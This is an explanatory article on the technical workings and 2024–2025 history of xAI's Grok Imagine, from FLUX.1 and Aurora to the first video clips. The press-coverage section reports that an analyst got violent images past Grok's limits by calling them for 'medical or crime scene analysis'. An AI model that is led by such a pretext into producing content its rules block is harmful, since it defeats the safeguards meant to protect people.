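# The development of xAI's Grok Imagine, from the Aurora image model to version 1.0

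## How image and video generators work

Grok Imagine is the image and video generator that the American company xAI builds into its chatbot, Grok, and into the social network X. A user types a description or supplies a picture, and the tool returns still images or a short video clip. It began with Aurora, a still-image model that xAI released in December 2024. xAI added six-second video clips in the summer of 2025, then released version 0.9 in October 2025 and version 1.0 in February 2026.

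xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and dates from 2023. Grok is its family of large language models, and X, formerly Twitter, is both the place where many people meet Grok and a supply of fresh text for it, at roughly 350 million posts a day. Those figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the rocket company's stock-market listing, which also dates the mergers: xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. The AI company has since taken the name SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

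xAI has published little about the inside of its generators, but the general machinery is well documented. One useful guide is Ethan He, an engineer who worked on Nvidia's Cosmos video model, moved to xAI in mid-2025 to help build Grok Imagine, and has since left. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, a podcast interview, Ethan He declined to describe xAI's own recipe, called the process "quite standard" and took examples from Cosmos. The interview is therefore good evidence for how such models work in general, and weak evidence for any particular number inside Grok Imagine.

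### Predicting tokens and removing noise

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A generator has to produce millions of these numbers that together form a coherent picture that matches the prompt. Most generators do this in one of two ways.

An autoregressive model builds a picture much as a chatbot builds a sentence. One network first turns pictures into sequences of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of codes for small image patches. The main network then predicts the tokens in order. Given the prompt and the first 500 tokens, for example, it assigns a probability to every code that could come next, draws one, and moves to the next position. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these predictions: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … A grid of 32 by 32 patches needs 1,024 predictions. xAI announced Aurora as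 a model of this type.

This approach is attractive because words and image patches can share one sequence, so a single network can handle both. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes its drawbacks as of 2021. Generating tokens one at a time is slow, and long sequences take a lot of computation, so builders had to compress pictures heavily and lost detail. A picture also has no natural reading order, and forcing its patches into a line loses some of its two-dimensional structure. Rombach and colleagues were arguing for the rival method, diffusion, and Aurora's release three years later suggests that none of these problems made the approach unworkable.

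That rival method is diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to a real picture, anywhere from a little to enough to hide it completely. The network estimates the noise in the result, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats. All parts of the picture form together, rather than one patch at a time.

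Many recent video models use flow matching, a close relative of this procedure. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of open video models from Alibaba, gives the formulas. Let x₀ be pure noise and x₁ a real video. Training picks a point on the straight line between them, x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the video. Generation starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps.

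A single large step would produce a blurred video, because almost any video is compatible with the noise at the start and the model's best prediction is an average of many videos. Each small step rules some of them out and sharpens the next prediction. *Wan* puts the usual number of steps at around 50, while Ethan He spoke of about 100 for models of this kind. Commercial services usually run far fewer, because a second round of training called step distillation teaches a model to take bigger steps.

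A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors. At each layer, the main network compares every part of the emerging picture with those vectors and draws in information from the most relevant ones, a process called cross-attention. Many systems also use guidance, which runs each step with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference the prompt made. In Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, guidance lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 23.31 to 12.63. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better.

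### The compressor

Both methods would need too much computation to be practical on raw pixels. Ethan He gave the example of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, which would give the network a million tokens. Much of that computation would be wasted, because most of the information in an image file describes fine texture that people barely notice.

Builders therefore first train a compressor, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a picture into a much smaller grid, in which each position holds a short list of numbers describing a patch, and its decoder turns that grid back into pixels. The two are trained together to return a picture close to the original. The generator works entirely in the space of these smaller grids, called the latent space, and the decoder runs at the end to produce the visible result.

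According to Ethan He, people have tried using existing video compression formats, such as MP4, for generators, but the resulting codes were extremely hard for networks to learn from. A VAE is trained with a mild penalty that keeps the latent numbers close to a standard bell curve. The penalty helps produce the kind of smooth space in which gradual denoising can work, where a small change in the numbers tends to make a small change in the picture.

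Moderate compression worked best when Rombach and colleagues trained diffusion models with the picture's width and height reduced by factors of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, using the same computing budget for each. At factors of 1 and 2, training was slow because the diffusion model had to process imperceptible detail. At 32, quality soon stopped improving because the compressor had discarded too much information. Factors from 4 to 16 gave good results, and after two million training steps the model at factor 8 scored 38 FID points better than the one trained on raw pixels.

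A video compressor also shortens the time dimension. Neighbouring frames are mostly alike, so one latent frame can represent several real ones. The compressor in *Wan* reduces width and height by a factor of 8 each and time by a factor of 4, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. It encodes the first frame separately, without compression in time, so it can also handle still images. It is causal, meaning later frames don't affect how it encodes earlier ones.

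*Seedance 1.0* (2025), the report on another video model, states that the reconstruction quality of the compressor, a VAE, sets an upper bound on how realistic and clear the output can be. In the comparisons in *Wan*, some compressors blurred lips and distorted lettering when they encoded and decoded a real video, with no generation involved. Garbled text in a generated clip may therefore come partly from the decoder, as well as from the model's grasp of the prompt.

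### One clip in numbers

A ten-second clip at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 24 frames a second has 240 frames, or about 221 million pixels. Compressing it by a factor of 8 in width, 8 in height and 4 in time leaves 60 latent frames of 160 by 90 positions, or 864,000 positions in total. *Wan* then merges each 2-by-2 square of positions into one token, so the main network receives about 216,000 tokens.

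These figures are illustrative. xAI has not published details of its compression, and designs differ enough that the true count for a Grok Imagine clip could be several times higher or lower. *Seedance 1.0* compresses width and height by 16 and skips the merging, which also gives 216,000 positions. Step Video, a design that *Wan* lists for comparison, compresses time by 8 and width and height by 16, which would leave 108,000. Another, SVD, does not compress time and would leave almost 3.5 million.

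Token counts matter because a transformer relates the parts of its input to one another through an operation called attention. Pairing a video compressor with a diffusion transformer is now the typical design, according to *FrameForge* (2026), and in most such models every token attends to every other. With 216,000 tokens, that is about 47 billion pairs in every layer at every denoising step. Doubling the tokens quadruples the pairs. Computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the token count, so total computation grows faster than the token count but slower than its square, and gets closer to the square as clips get longer. The next table applies the compression from the example to two lengths and two frame sizes, where 480p means about 854 by 480 pixels.

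| Clip at 24 frames a second | Tokens (approx.) | Attention pairs, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds, 480p | 58,000 | 1 |
| 10 seconds, 480p | 96,000 | 2.8 |
| 6 seconds, 720p | 130,000 | 5.1 |
| 10 seconds, 720p | 216,000 | 14 |

Measured times on open models follow this pattern quite closely. In the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a 720p clip of 121 frames takes 28 seconds to generate and one of 241 frames takes 97 seconds, so doubling the length more than triples the time. With sparse attention, which skips many of the pairs, the longer clip takes 58 seconds.

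Raising the resolution increases computing time just as sharply. *WaveAlign* (2026) reports that a small Wan model on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, took over five minutes to generate 81 frames at 720p and about 25 minutes at 1080p. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels, but generation took roughly five times as long, close to the square of 2.25. Attention accounted for 73% of the time at 720p and 90% at 1080p.

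The ratios between these times are relevant to Grok Imagine, but the absolute times do not carry over to other systems because they depend on the size of the model, the number of chips and the shortcuts used. Two larger open models needed 151 and 182 seconds to generate 96 frames at 720p, even with eight H100s, according to *CustomX* (2025). To make longer or sharper clips, a company has to use more computing power on each one, compress more heavily and risk losing detail, or find ways to skip part of the computation.

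Sequence length also affects training. *Wan* started with still images only 256 pixels across, because long video sequences slowed training so much that the model would have processed too little data. It then added five-second clips at very low resolution, before moving up to 480p and finally 720p.

### Why compressing time delays a live response

Compression in time reduces the computation needed for an ordinary clip, with almost no drawback. Without it, the example would have four times as many tokens and about sixteen times as many attention pairs. The compression becomes a disadvantage when someone wants to steer a video while it plays, as in a game or a conversation with an animated character.

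A decoder that turns one latent frame into four real frames delivers them as a group. At 24 frames a second, each group lasts about 167 milliseconds, and an instruction that arrives just after the model has started a group cannot change the picture until the next one. Ethan He put the acceptable delay for real-time voice conversation at about 200 milliseconds. Grouping alone can use up most of that delay, before counting the network's computing time. Working frame by frame removes this wait but brings back the longer token sequence.

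A second obstacle is that the usual models denoise all frames at once, so no frame is ready until the whole clip is. *VIGOR* (2026) contrasts them with causal models, which generate frames in sequence and keep the results of earlier computation in memory. Causal models give up some of the all-to-all attention that keeps a clip consistent, but they can start showing video almost immediately. Many of them also combine the two methods of generation, predicting the video piece by piece and using diffusion to make each piece.

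Live systems have improved, though their delays still vary widely. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes a 720p system that runs on one desktop graphics card at up to 16 frames a second and takes 1.2 seconds to show the effect of a user's action. *Streaming-AAA* (2026) describes a game video generator that runs its diffusion model and decoder on separate chips. Each pass of the diffusion model takes 93 milliseconds and produces four frames, and the system responds in about 200 milliseconds at 1080p. Generating frames in groups can therefore be fast enough for some live uses if each pass is very short.

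### Five measures of progress

Five measures make it possible to compare one version of Grok Imagine with the next: clip length, resolution, sound, prompt following and motion quality.

Clip length is the number of seconds of video that the model produces in a single generation, and resolution is the size of the frame in pixels. Both appear in a specification, and anyone with the file can check them. Frame size does not guarantee detail, however. A 720p file can look soft if compression has removed the fine texture or if a program has enlarged a smaller picture.

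A company can also state whether its model produces sound and whether it generates the sound together with the picture. But a person has to watch and listen to a clip to judge whether the speech matches the lip movements and whether the sound of a door slamming comes as it shuts.

Prompt following is how closely the output matches the request, and it can't be judged from a specification. People write short prompts, but the descriptions used in training are long, so many services have a language model rewrite the prompt before generation, a step users rarely see. In one example from *Wan*, the language model turns a single sentence about a motor-boat chasing dolphins into a paragraph that adds a driver in a life jacket and safety helmet, a bright blue sky and a few white clouds. The result may be a better video, but the user asked for none of those details, so a fair evaluation compares the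 clip with the original prompt.

Motion quality covers whether things move smoothly and plausibly and keep their shape as they move. *Wan* includes an automatic benchmark, Wan-Bench, that estimates the amount of movement between frames, uses a detector trained on 20,000 labelled AI images to find malformed people, and uses a vision-language model to look for objects that pass through each other or defy gravity. Each test catches only part of what a viewer would notice. For example, the movement score rises with the amount of motion, so video from a violently shaking camera could score well. Wan-Bench was created because older automatic scores, including FID, agreed poorly with human perception.

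Human judgement therefore remains the standard for assessing prompt following, motion and much of sound. Evaluators usually show people two clips without naming the models and ask which they prefer. This preference does not show how well a clip did on each measure, since a viewer may choose it for its lighting and overlook a missing object. The input also affects what is being tested. In text-to-video, the model has to invent the whole scene from words, while in image-to-video, a picture already fixes the people, setting and composition, so the test is mainly of how well the model animates them.

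## From a licensed model to Aurora, August 2024 to spring 2025

### FLUX.1, Grok's first image generator

For almost four months, Grok made its pictures with FLUX.1, an image model from the start-up Black Forest Labs. On 13 August 2024 xAI released an early version of Grok-2, a new language model, to paying subscribers on X. In the announcement, *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), xAI said it was also "experimenting" with FLUX.1. It called this a collaboration and gave no terms.

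Black Forest Labs had launched only twelve days earlier, though its team was well known for inventing latent diffusion, the method in Rombach and colleagues' paper. In its launch post, Black Forest Labs (2024) said that FLUX.1 had 12 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and was trained with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The model came in three variants that differed in quality, speed and licence, and xAI did not say which one Grok used. Black Forest Labs also promised a detailed technical report, but almost a year later Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, had to work out the design from the source code because no official documentation existed.

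Early testers found FLUX.1 good but uneven. In Tom's Guide's *Grok can make images using Flux*, a reporter got a convincing portrait of newlyweds outside the Sydney Opera House, but a request for a breakdancer with adoring fans cheering her on produced a picture with electric fans. In a test carried by Michigan Public (2024), the US broadcaster NPR found garbled lettering and a poor likeness of Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate.

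Most press coverage was about what Grok would draw. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) reported that users easily made pictures of Mickey Mouse and the Simpsons, and that one analyst got violent scenes by telling Grok they were for "medical or crime scene analysis". The limits that existed followed no obvious rule. Goldman's *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot* (2024) described getting images of Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump, while Grok refused to show Kamala Harris in handcuffs.

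When Goldman asked for a nude picture of Taylor Swift, Grok returned a picture of her clothed, with the description "Taylor Swift in a professional setting". That wording suggests that Grok's language model rewrote the request before FLUX.1 received it. If so, at least some of the limits were in xAI's chatbot and would have remained after a change of image model.

xAI's announcements do not explain why it wanted a model of its own. Musk said in August that Grok's own image system was under development and that people could use FLUX.1 until it was ready, according to Tom's Guide, so FLUX.1 was a stopgap from the start. The likely motives are ordinary ones: an in-house model would free xAI from a supplier's prices and release dates, and would let its engineers join image generation more closely to the language model.

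### Two releases in three days

The replacement first appeared on Saturday 7 December 2024, without an announcement. Users found a new entry in Grok's model menu, "Grok 2 + Aurora (beta)", and began posting its images on X. The entry disappeared later that day, according to TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new AI features. By Sunday afternoon the menu offered "Grok 2 + Flux (beta)" instead, according to Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* (2024).

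Nobody at xAI publicly explained the withdrawal at the time. TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while* (2024) reports that Musk called the release a mistake, but the post it quotes reads only "Just the beta version, but it will improve very fast". An accident is plausible, since the formal announcement was two days away, but a short public trial would have looked the same to outsiders.

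That weekend it was also unclear whether Aurora was new or a modified FLUX.1. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) notes that Chris Park, an X employee, called it "brand new". xAI more or less settled the question in its formal announcement on Monday 9 December, which described a different kind of network from FLUX.1. Aurora went live in "select countries" that day, and xAI promised it to everyone within a week. X had just opened Grok to non-paying users, so Aurora soon had a much larger potential audience than FLUX.1 had in August.

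Musk tried to drop the name "Aurora" almost immediately. "Just think of Grok as doing anything," he wrote in a post that Visconti quoted for the news site Teslarati. xAI still used the name in its next announcement, and it remained in use.

### What xAI disclosed about the design

xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora's technical design in only a few sentences. It calls the model "an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" trained to predict the next token in data that mixes text and images, and says the training data consisted of "billions of examples from the internet".

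Unlike FLUX.1, Aurora is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture token by token. xAI did not describe the tokens, so outsiders do not know how many make up a picture or how large a patch each one covers. xAI also did not explain how Aurora turns the tokens back into pixels. Some systems use a diffusion model for that step, and the announcement does not rule out that Aurora does too.

A mixture-of-experts network is a way to make a model larger without making every prediction proportionally more expensive. In an ordinary transformer, each layer follows its attention step with a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. All tokens pass through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several of these networks side by side, called experts, and a small additional network called a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, keeps the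 k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1. If h is the vector that represents the token, the output of the layer is

y = g₁(h)·E₁(h) + … + g_k(h)·E_k(h),

where E₁ to E_k are the chosen experts and g₁ to g_k are their weights. Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two per token. It can then store about four times as much as the two experts alone could, while the computation for each token stays close to that of two. (These numbers are only an example. xAI published neither figure for Aurora.)

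The saved computation matters for an autoregressive image model, which may need a thousand or more predictions in a row for one picture. However, all the experts have to be in memory even though most are idle for any given token. The router can also end up sending nearly everything to a few experts, so builders usually add a training penalty that spreads the load. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to faces and another to lettering. Any division of labour emerges from training, and it often makes little sense to a human reader.

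In interleaved text and image data, the two alternate in a sequence, as on a web page with a paragraph, a photograph, a caption and then another photograph. Text-to-image models more commonly learn from pairs of one image and one caption. A network trained on interleaved sequences learns to use all the earlier text and images when it predicts what comes next.

This design could help with lettering in pictures. A model that has also been trained to predict text has learned a lot about spelling, and while drawing a sign it can use both the characters in the prompt and the letters it has already drawn. One picture in xAI's launch gallery came from a prompt for a comic panel with the words "Make it happen, yesterday" in a speech bubble. But the design doesn't guarantee good lettering, because a compressor that blurs small shapes will spoil correctly spelled words. Good lettering doesn't require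 this design either. Black Forest Labs listed typography among the strengths of FLUX.1, which uses flow matching.

For logos and likenesses, the training data probably matters more than the architecture. Web pages often put a name near a picture of the person or product, and billions of examples would include the famous people and products many times. A company's rules then determine how much of this users see. FLUX.1 had also drawn recognisable politicians and cartoon characters.

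The design's clearest advantage is in direct editing. The program can convert a user's photograph into tokens, place them at the start of the sequence, add an instruction such as "make the cat anime style", and have the network continue the sequence with the tokens of a new picture. Every new token can draw on every token of the original, so editing needs no separate mechanism. But the network redraws the whole picture, including the parts the user wanted to keep, so small details such as a face in the background can change.

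All of this is inferred from the general design. xAI published no experiment comparing Aurora with a similar model without experts, or with one trained only on captioned pictures, so it is impossible to tell how much any of these choices contributed. OpenAI made a related choice soon afterwards, announcing in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it had built its newest image generator into its language model GPT-4o. This suggests that OpenAI also saw promise in joining the two.

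xAI said it trained Aurora on billions of "examples". PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024) described these as billions of pictures, but an example could be a page with several pictures or perhaps a passage with none. xAI did not name the sites the data came from, or say whether the data included posts on X or was licensed. It also said the data gave Aurora "a deep understanding of the world", but offered no test of that.

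| | FLUX.1, August 2024 | Aurora, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Flow matching | Autoregressive, mixture-of-experts |
| Parameters | 12 billion | Not published |
| Picture size | 0.1 to 2 megapixels | Not published |
| Training data | Not described at launch | "Billions of examples from the internet" |
| Evidence of quality | Claimed lead over named rivals in five respects | Selected side-by-side pictures |

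xAI knew how to publish an evaluation when it wanted to. Its Grok-2 announcement in August had included scores on eight academic benchmarks, next to those of competing language models. For Aurora it released no scores and no results from blind human comparisons.

### The comparisons and the first tests

xAI instead showed what Aurora and four rivals made of the same prompts. The rivals were Google's Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Ideogram 2.0 and Flux.1 Pro, the strongest version of the model Grok had been using. Tech.co's *Musk Shows Off X’s New AI Aurora Image Generator…with Memes* lists some of the prompts: a Tesla Cybertruck under an aurora, stars in a galaxy spelling "Grok", a woman in a floral dress among glowing stones, and Nikola Tesla in a virtual-reality headset.

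Tech.co suspected that xAI had chosen some prompts because Aurora did well on them and other models struggled. The subjects do lean towards Musk's own companies. Image generators also produce a different picture each time they are given the same prompt, and xAI did not state how many attempts it made before picking one to show. With one picture per model, a reader cannot tell whether a better picture came from a better model or from chance.

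Several of the rivals' "failures" were also refusals. The Decoder pointed out that Imagen and DALL-E declined to draw Musk at all. This matters to someone who wants a picture of Musk, but the refusals reflect Google's and OpenAI's rules, not how well their models could have drawn his face. The AI newsletter Data Phoenix grouped Aurora with Ideogram 2.0 and Flux.1 Pro as models with very relaxed rules on real people.

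Outside testers got less consistent results than xAI's gallery showed. During the brief release on 7 December, TestingCatalog found Aurora about equal to FLUX.1 or slightly better on some prompts, and worse on others. This is probably the most useful early verdict because it compares Aurora with the model it was replacing, although the site didn't say how many prompts it tested. TechRadar called Aurora a significant upgrade but noted limbs of odd lengths and faces without pores.

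According to user reports in Neowin's *X made Grok's AI image generator Aurora available for a while* (2024), landscapes and still lifes mostly came out well, but the faults included distorted hands and objects that merged into each other. Viewers notice errors more easily in hands than in landscapes. xAI's own gallery included a close-up of a guitarist's hand holding a pick, so Aurora could evidently produce a hand good enough to show, but the reports suggest it could not do so reliably.

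The faults persisted after the formal release. In brief tests on 11 December, the photography site PetaPixel found that Aurora had trouble with hands and details and that its pictures generally looked uncanny, though some users were getting photorealistic results. PetaPixel added that most image generators at the time had the same trouble with hands.

Aurora was about as permissive as FLUX.1 had been. PetaPixel generated images of Joe Biden dancing ballet with Vladimir Putin; Xi Jinping and Boris Johnson on a date at an amusement park; and Mickey Mouse as a dictator. According to Engadget, TechCrunch got a picture of a bloodied Donald Trump, but no nudity. This evidence of Aurora's limits in December 2024 comes from a few reporters who each tried a few prompts.

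None of these tests was systematic. The testers did not hide which model had made a picture, and they mostly published the results they found striking. Together, the tests suggest that in December 2024 Aurora could make very realistic pictures, especially of famous faces and scenery, and was roughly level with FLUX.1 overall, but they do not show that it led the field.

### Editing and the developer release

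In December, xAI announced image editing with examples in which Aurora redrew a photograph of a cat in anime style, added a cowboy hat to a cartoon and added snow to a scene. The feature was not yet available, but xAI said users on X would get it "soon". In the meantime, they could ask Grok to change a picture it had just made, and a "draw me" button produced portraits based on a person's X profile. Users later seriously misused the ability to edit uploaded photographs of real people.

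In a follow-up post within days of the launch, xAI promised Aurora on its API "in the coming weeks", but developers also had to wait, in their case about three months. The entry in xAI's *Release Notes*, dated 19 March 2025, lists an image generation model as available but doesn't include its name, price or limits.

The other details come from press reports and a copy of xAI's developer guide. Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) names the model as grok-2-image-1212 and lists a price of 7 US cents per image. Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI expands developer tools with groundbreaking image generation API* (2025) confirms the name and describes the model as the first image model on xAI's API. Given xAI's promise in December, the model was almost certainly Aurora or a close descendant, though the release notes do not mention Aurora by name.

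xAI charged 7 cents per image, while its former supplier, Black Forest Labs, charged about 5 cents, according to DigiBanglaTech's *xAI Introduces Image Generation to Its API* (2025). The article also reported that xAI's API had a limit of five requests per second. Each request could return up to ten images, so ten cost 70 cents.

Developers got few controls for that price. Apidog's *Image Generations*, a copy of xAI's guide from April 2025, shows that the model took a text prompt and returned JPG files. It did not accept a picture as input, so the editing that xAI had advertised in December was missing here too. Developers could not set quality, size or style, options that came only with later models such as Image 2.0 in 2026. The guide does not give the resolution, but AI SDK's *xAI Grok Provider*, the documentation for an independent programming toolkit, lists a default of 1,024 by 768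 pixels, or about 0.8 megapixels.

The guide also confirms that xAI had a chat model rewrite every prompt, and that the API returned the new version with the picture. In the guide's example, "A cat in a tree" becomes a description of a grey cat with green eyes on a thick branch in a suburban backyard, its fur ruffled by a breeze. The new prompt begins with "3D render", so a developer who expected a photograph would have got something else, and the API had no style setting to correct it.

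OpenAI released its GPT-4o image generator on 25 March, six days after xAI's developer release, and users made more than 700 million pictures with it in the first week. On 23 April OpenAI made the same technology available to developers and advertised accurate text in pictures as one of its strengths (*Introducing our latest image generation model in the API*, 2025). By then, xAI's December comparison with DALL-E 3 no longer showed how Aurora performed against OpenAI's best model.

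## The first video clips, March to September 2025

### The purchase of Hotshot

Aurora made only still pictures. In January 2025 Musk reportedly said that xAI would release a video model within a few months. On 17 March Aakash Sastry, chief executive of the San Francisco video start-up Hotshot, announced that xAI had bought his company. He gave no price, according to SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025). Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented Hotshot, confirmed the sale the next day. ETCentric's *With Hotshot Purchase, xAI to Bring Generative Video to Grok* (2025) quotes Musk's reply to Sastry's post, "Cool AI video coming soon!", and puts Hotshot's staff at between 10 and 20 people.

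This small team had built three video models in about two years. The first, Hotshot-XL, was close to an add-on. Hotshot described it as a text-to-GIF model that worked alongside Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open image generator, including versions of the generator that users had adapted to a style or a person. A user who wanted GIFs of their dog could therefore adapt the image generator with photographs of the dog, which are usually easier to find than suitable videos.

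The next model could turn text directly into high-definition video. Hotshot's *ACT 1* explains that the main difficulty is finding training data, because captioned images are abundant but video datasets of the same size and quality are rare. The team got around this for its third model, called Hotshot, by training on images and videos together. The model made clips of up to 10 seconds at 1,280 by 720 pixels, and VentureBeat reported its release in August 2024 as a public "early preview".

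SiliconANGLE's *Hotshot debuts new AI model for generating video clips* (2024) describes how the team made this third model. The team collected 600 million video clips and one billion images. Existing captioning models did not describe the clips well enough, so the team trained one of them further on 300,000 hand-captioned clips and used it to caption the rest. The team also built its own autoencoder to compress the videos. It then trained the video model for four months on several thousand Nvidia H100 chips.

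Some of these details are uncertain. Best of AI's *How a 4 Person Team Built Sora* (2024), a summary of the team's own account, gives 200 million captioned videos rather than 600 million clips, but the figures could both be right, since one video can supply several clips. SiliconANGLE's 2025 article lists the chips as A100s, an older type, while its 2024 article lists H100s. H100s are more likely, because the 2024 article appeared within days of the model's release and quoted the team's blog post.

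The same summary describes the third model as a diffusion transformer and reports that users preferred its output to that of other public text-to-video models 70% of the time. Hotshot ran this test itself, and the summary does not name the competing models. Still, xAI was acquiring a team that had taken a video model from raw data to a public service.

### What became of Hotshot's work

Sastry wrote that his team would "continue scaling" its work on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, which then had 200,000 Nvidia chips. Hotshot had begun closing its service on 14 March and gave customers until 30 March to download their videos. Sastry would not tell reporters whether the whole team was moving to xAI, according to Dataconomy (2025).

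xAI does not seem to have explained what it did with Hotshot's model or data. The best clue comes from Ethan He, the former xAI engineer. ZenML's *Building Production Video Generation and World Models at Scale*, a summary of his account, states that the Grok Imagine team began with no infrastructure, no data pipelines and no trained models, and released version 0.9 within three months. If so, version 0.9 was not a continuation of Hotshot's model, and the team did not inherit Hotshot's system for preparing data either.

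That account does not rule out a smaller role for Hotshot. Its former staff may have worked on Grok Imagine, and their experience would have been useful even if xAI discarded their code. The account also concerns the October 2025 release, so it leaves open whether Hotshot's work went into the clips that users were already making in August. There was enough time for that, since nearly five months passed between the purchase and the first release, and Hotshot had trained its third model in four months.

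### From a waiting list to a free trial

Musk began to promote the new tool on 24 July, when he wrote about "bringing back Vine, but in AI form". Vine was a six-second video service that Twitter shut down in 2017. On 28 July he posted a six-second sample with the words "Working out the bugs on @Grok video", according to the trade site Social Media Today. People could join a waiting list for "the fastest image and video generation experience" on a new screen in the Grok app.

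The main report on these previews is a 30 July NBC News article by Bruna Horvath, which the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites in a request for an official investigation of the tool. A copy titled *xAI teases Grok video generator* appears on NBC News Clone, an imitation site whose operators say they adapted the text, so its wording may differ slightly from the original. According to this copy, only some xAI employees and selected influencers had access at that point. Grok's official X account announced that the feature, named Imagine and "powered by Aurora", would make "instant videos with sound from text prompts", and told people to subscribe and join the waiting list for early access in October. Gülen (2025) also reported the limited access and quoted a post in which Musk urged people to subscribe to try the "video generation beta".

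xAI's published plans were to release a coding model in August, a multimodal agent in September and video generation in October, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Elon Musk’s xAI to launch text-to-video feature for Grok chatbot*. But paying users got Imagine about two months early, on the weekend of 2 and 3 August. The Consumer Federation of America dates the release to Monday 4 August, perhaps because many people first noticed it then. xAI later labelled this first video model version 0.1.

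Access required a subscription to either SuperGrok, at $30 a month, or Premium+, the top tier of X, at $35, according to Schwartz's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*. Reports differ on which phones could run the tool. MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds* mentions only Apple's iOS, but Timothy Beck Werth's Mashable review of 4 August, reposted by the blog techandroidgu (2025), lists both the iOS and Android apps. Android users therefore had the tool either from the start or within a day or two.

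Musk presented the release as unfinished. On 3 August he wrote that Imagine "should get better almost every day" and that xAI had an improved version of the app every few days. This makes the early reviews harder to interpret, because reviewers who tested the tool a week apart may have used different versions.

In the week after the launch, xAI made Imagine free in the United States for a limited time. X also added a "Make video with Grok" option to still images in its app, so people could animate a picture without leaving their feed, and a web version was on the way. Musk said the best videos would get their own feed. Social Media Today, which reported these changes, noted that animating still pictures was not new. TikTok had introduced a similar feature in some markets in May, YouTube had added one a few weeks before xAI, and Instagram was working on one.

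The only usage figures from the launch are Musk's. ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025) quotes a post in which he wrote that users had generated 14 million images one day and over 20 million the next. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* attributes to him a total of more than 34 million in two days, probably the sum of those two numbers. eWeek put this total under a heading about "millions of clips", but Musk was counting images. Each prompt produced several still images and users animated only some of them, so the number of videos was probably much smaller.

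### How a user made a clip

To make a clip, the user typed or spoke a request, and Imagine returned a set of still images. The user then chose one for Imagine to animate. Users could also upload a picture of their own to animate instead.

Users chose one of four animation settings: Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy. Spicy allowed sexualised content, and Custom presumably let users describe the movement they wanted.

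xAI's announcement of videos "from text prompts" was therefore true only in a loose sense. A prompt could lead to a video, but always through a still image. Werth's review and Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* both noted that Imagine could not make a video from text alone, as Google's Veo 3 could.

The two-step method lets users look through several still images and reject the bad ones before the system animates one. This saves computation, because a still image takes much less than a video. Users also know roughly what the clip will look like, because the chosen image normally becomes its first frame.

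The disadvantage is that mistakes in the picture carry over to the video. If the still image shows a rabbit with five legs, the model has to animate that rabbit. A single picture also describes events poorly. For "a man opens a door and finds a tiger", the starting image either shows the tiger too early or leaves it for the animation step to create.

### Six seconds, probably at 480p

The first clips lasted about six seconds. Musk's sample of 28 July was that long, and an xAI employee said six seconds was the maximum, according to the NBC News copy. *Elon Musk’s Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos* (Burga, 2025) reported the same length before the launch, and Schwartz reported it afterwards.

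Tom's Guide and MediaPost wrote that the clips lasted 15 seconds, but neither gave a source. Tom's Guide was also careless with figures, listing Premium+ at $84 a year, which conflicts with Schwartz's $35 a month. Later evidence also supports six seconds. TechSpot reported that xAI presented 10-second clips as a new feature when it released version 1.0 in February 2026, which would make no sense if users had been making 15-second clips since August.

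Some reports give the clip length as six minutes, which is almost certainly a mistake for six seconds. A six-minute clip would be 60 times as long and need about 3,600 times as many attention pairs.

The resolution of the first clips is less certain, because xAI does not seem to have published it. It was probably below 720p, since xAI announced 720p as another new feature of version 1.0. Web pages usually give 480p, which is a common size for fast video models and consistent with what else is known, but the evidence for it is weak. For example, *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026), a blog post that the retailer Basenor published seven months after the launch, gives 480p and calls its specifications "verified", but gets at least one technical detail wrong.

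If the first clips were 480p, they were shorter and lower in resolution than those Hotshot had offered a year earlier. xAI, which had bought Hotshot, surely knew that longer and sharper clips were possible, but these take far more computation. xAI probably wanted clips that were quick and cheap enough to make in very large numbers.

### Sound effects, music and gibberish

Imagine added sound automatically, which some competing tools still could not do. Schwartz described the sound as "synced" with the picture but did not report testing the timing.

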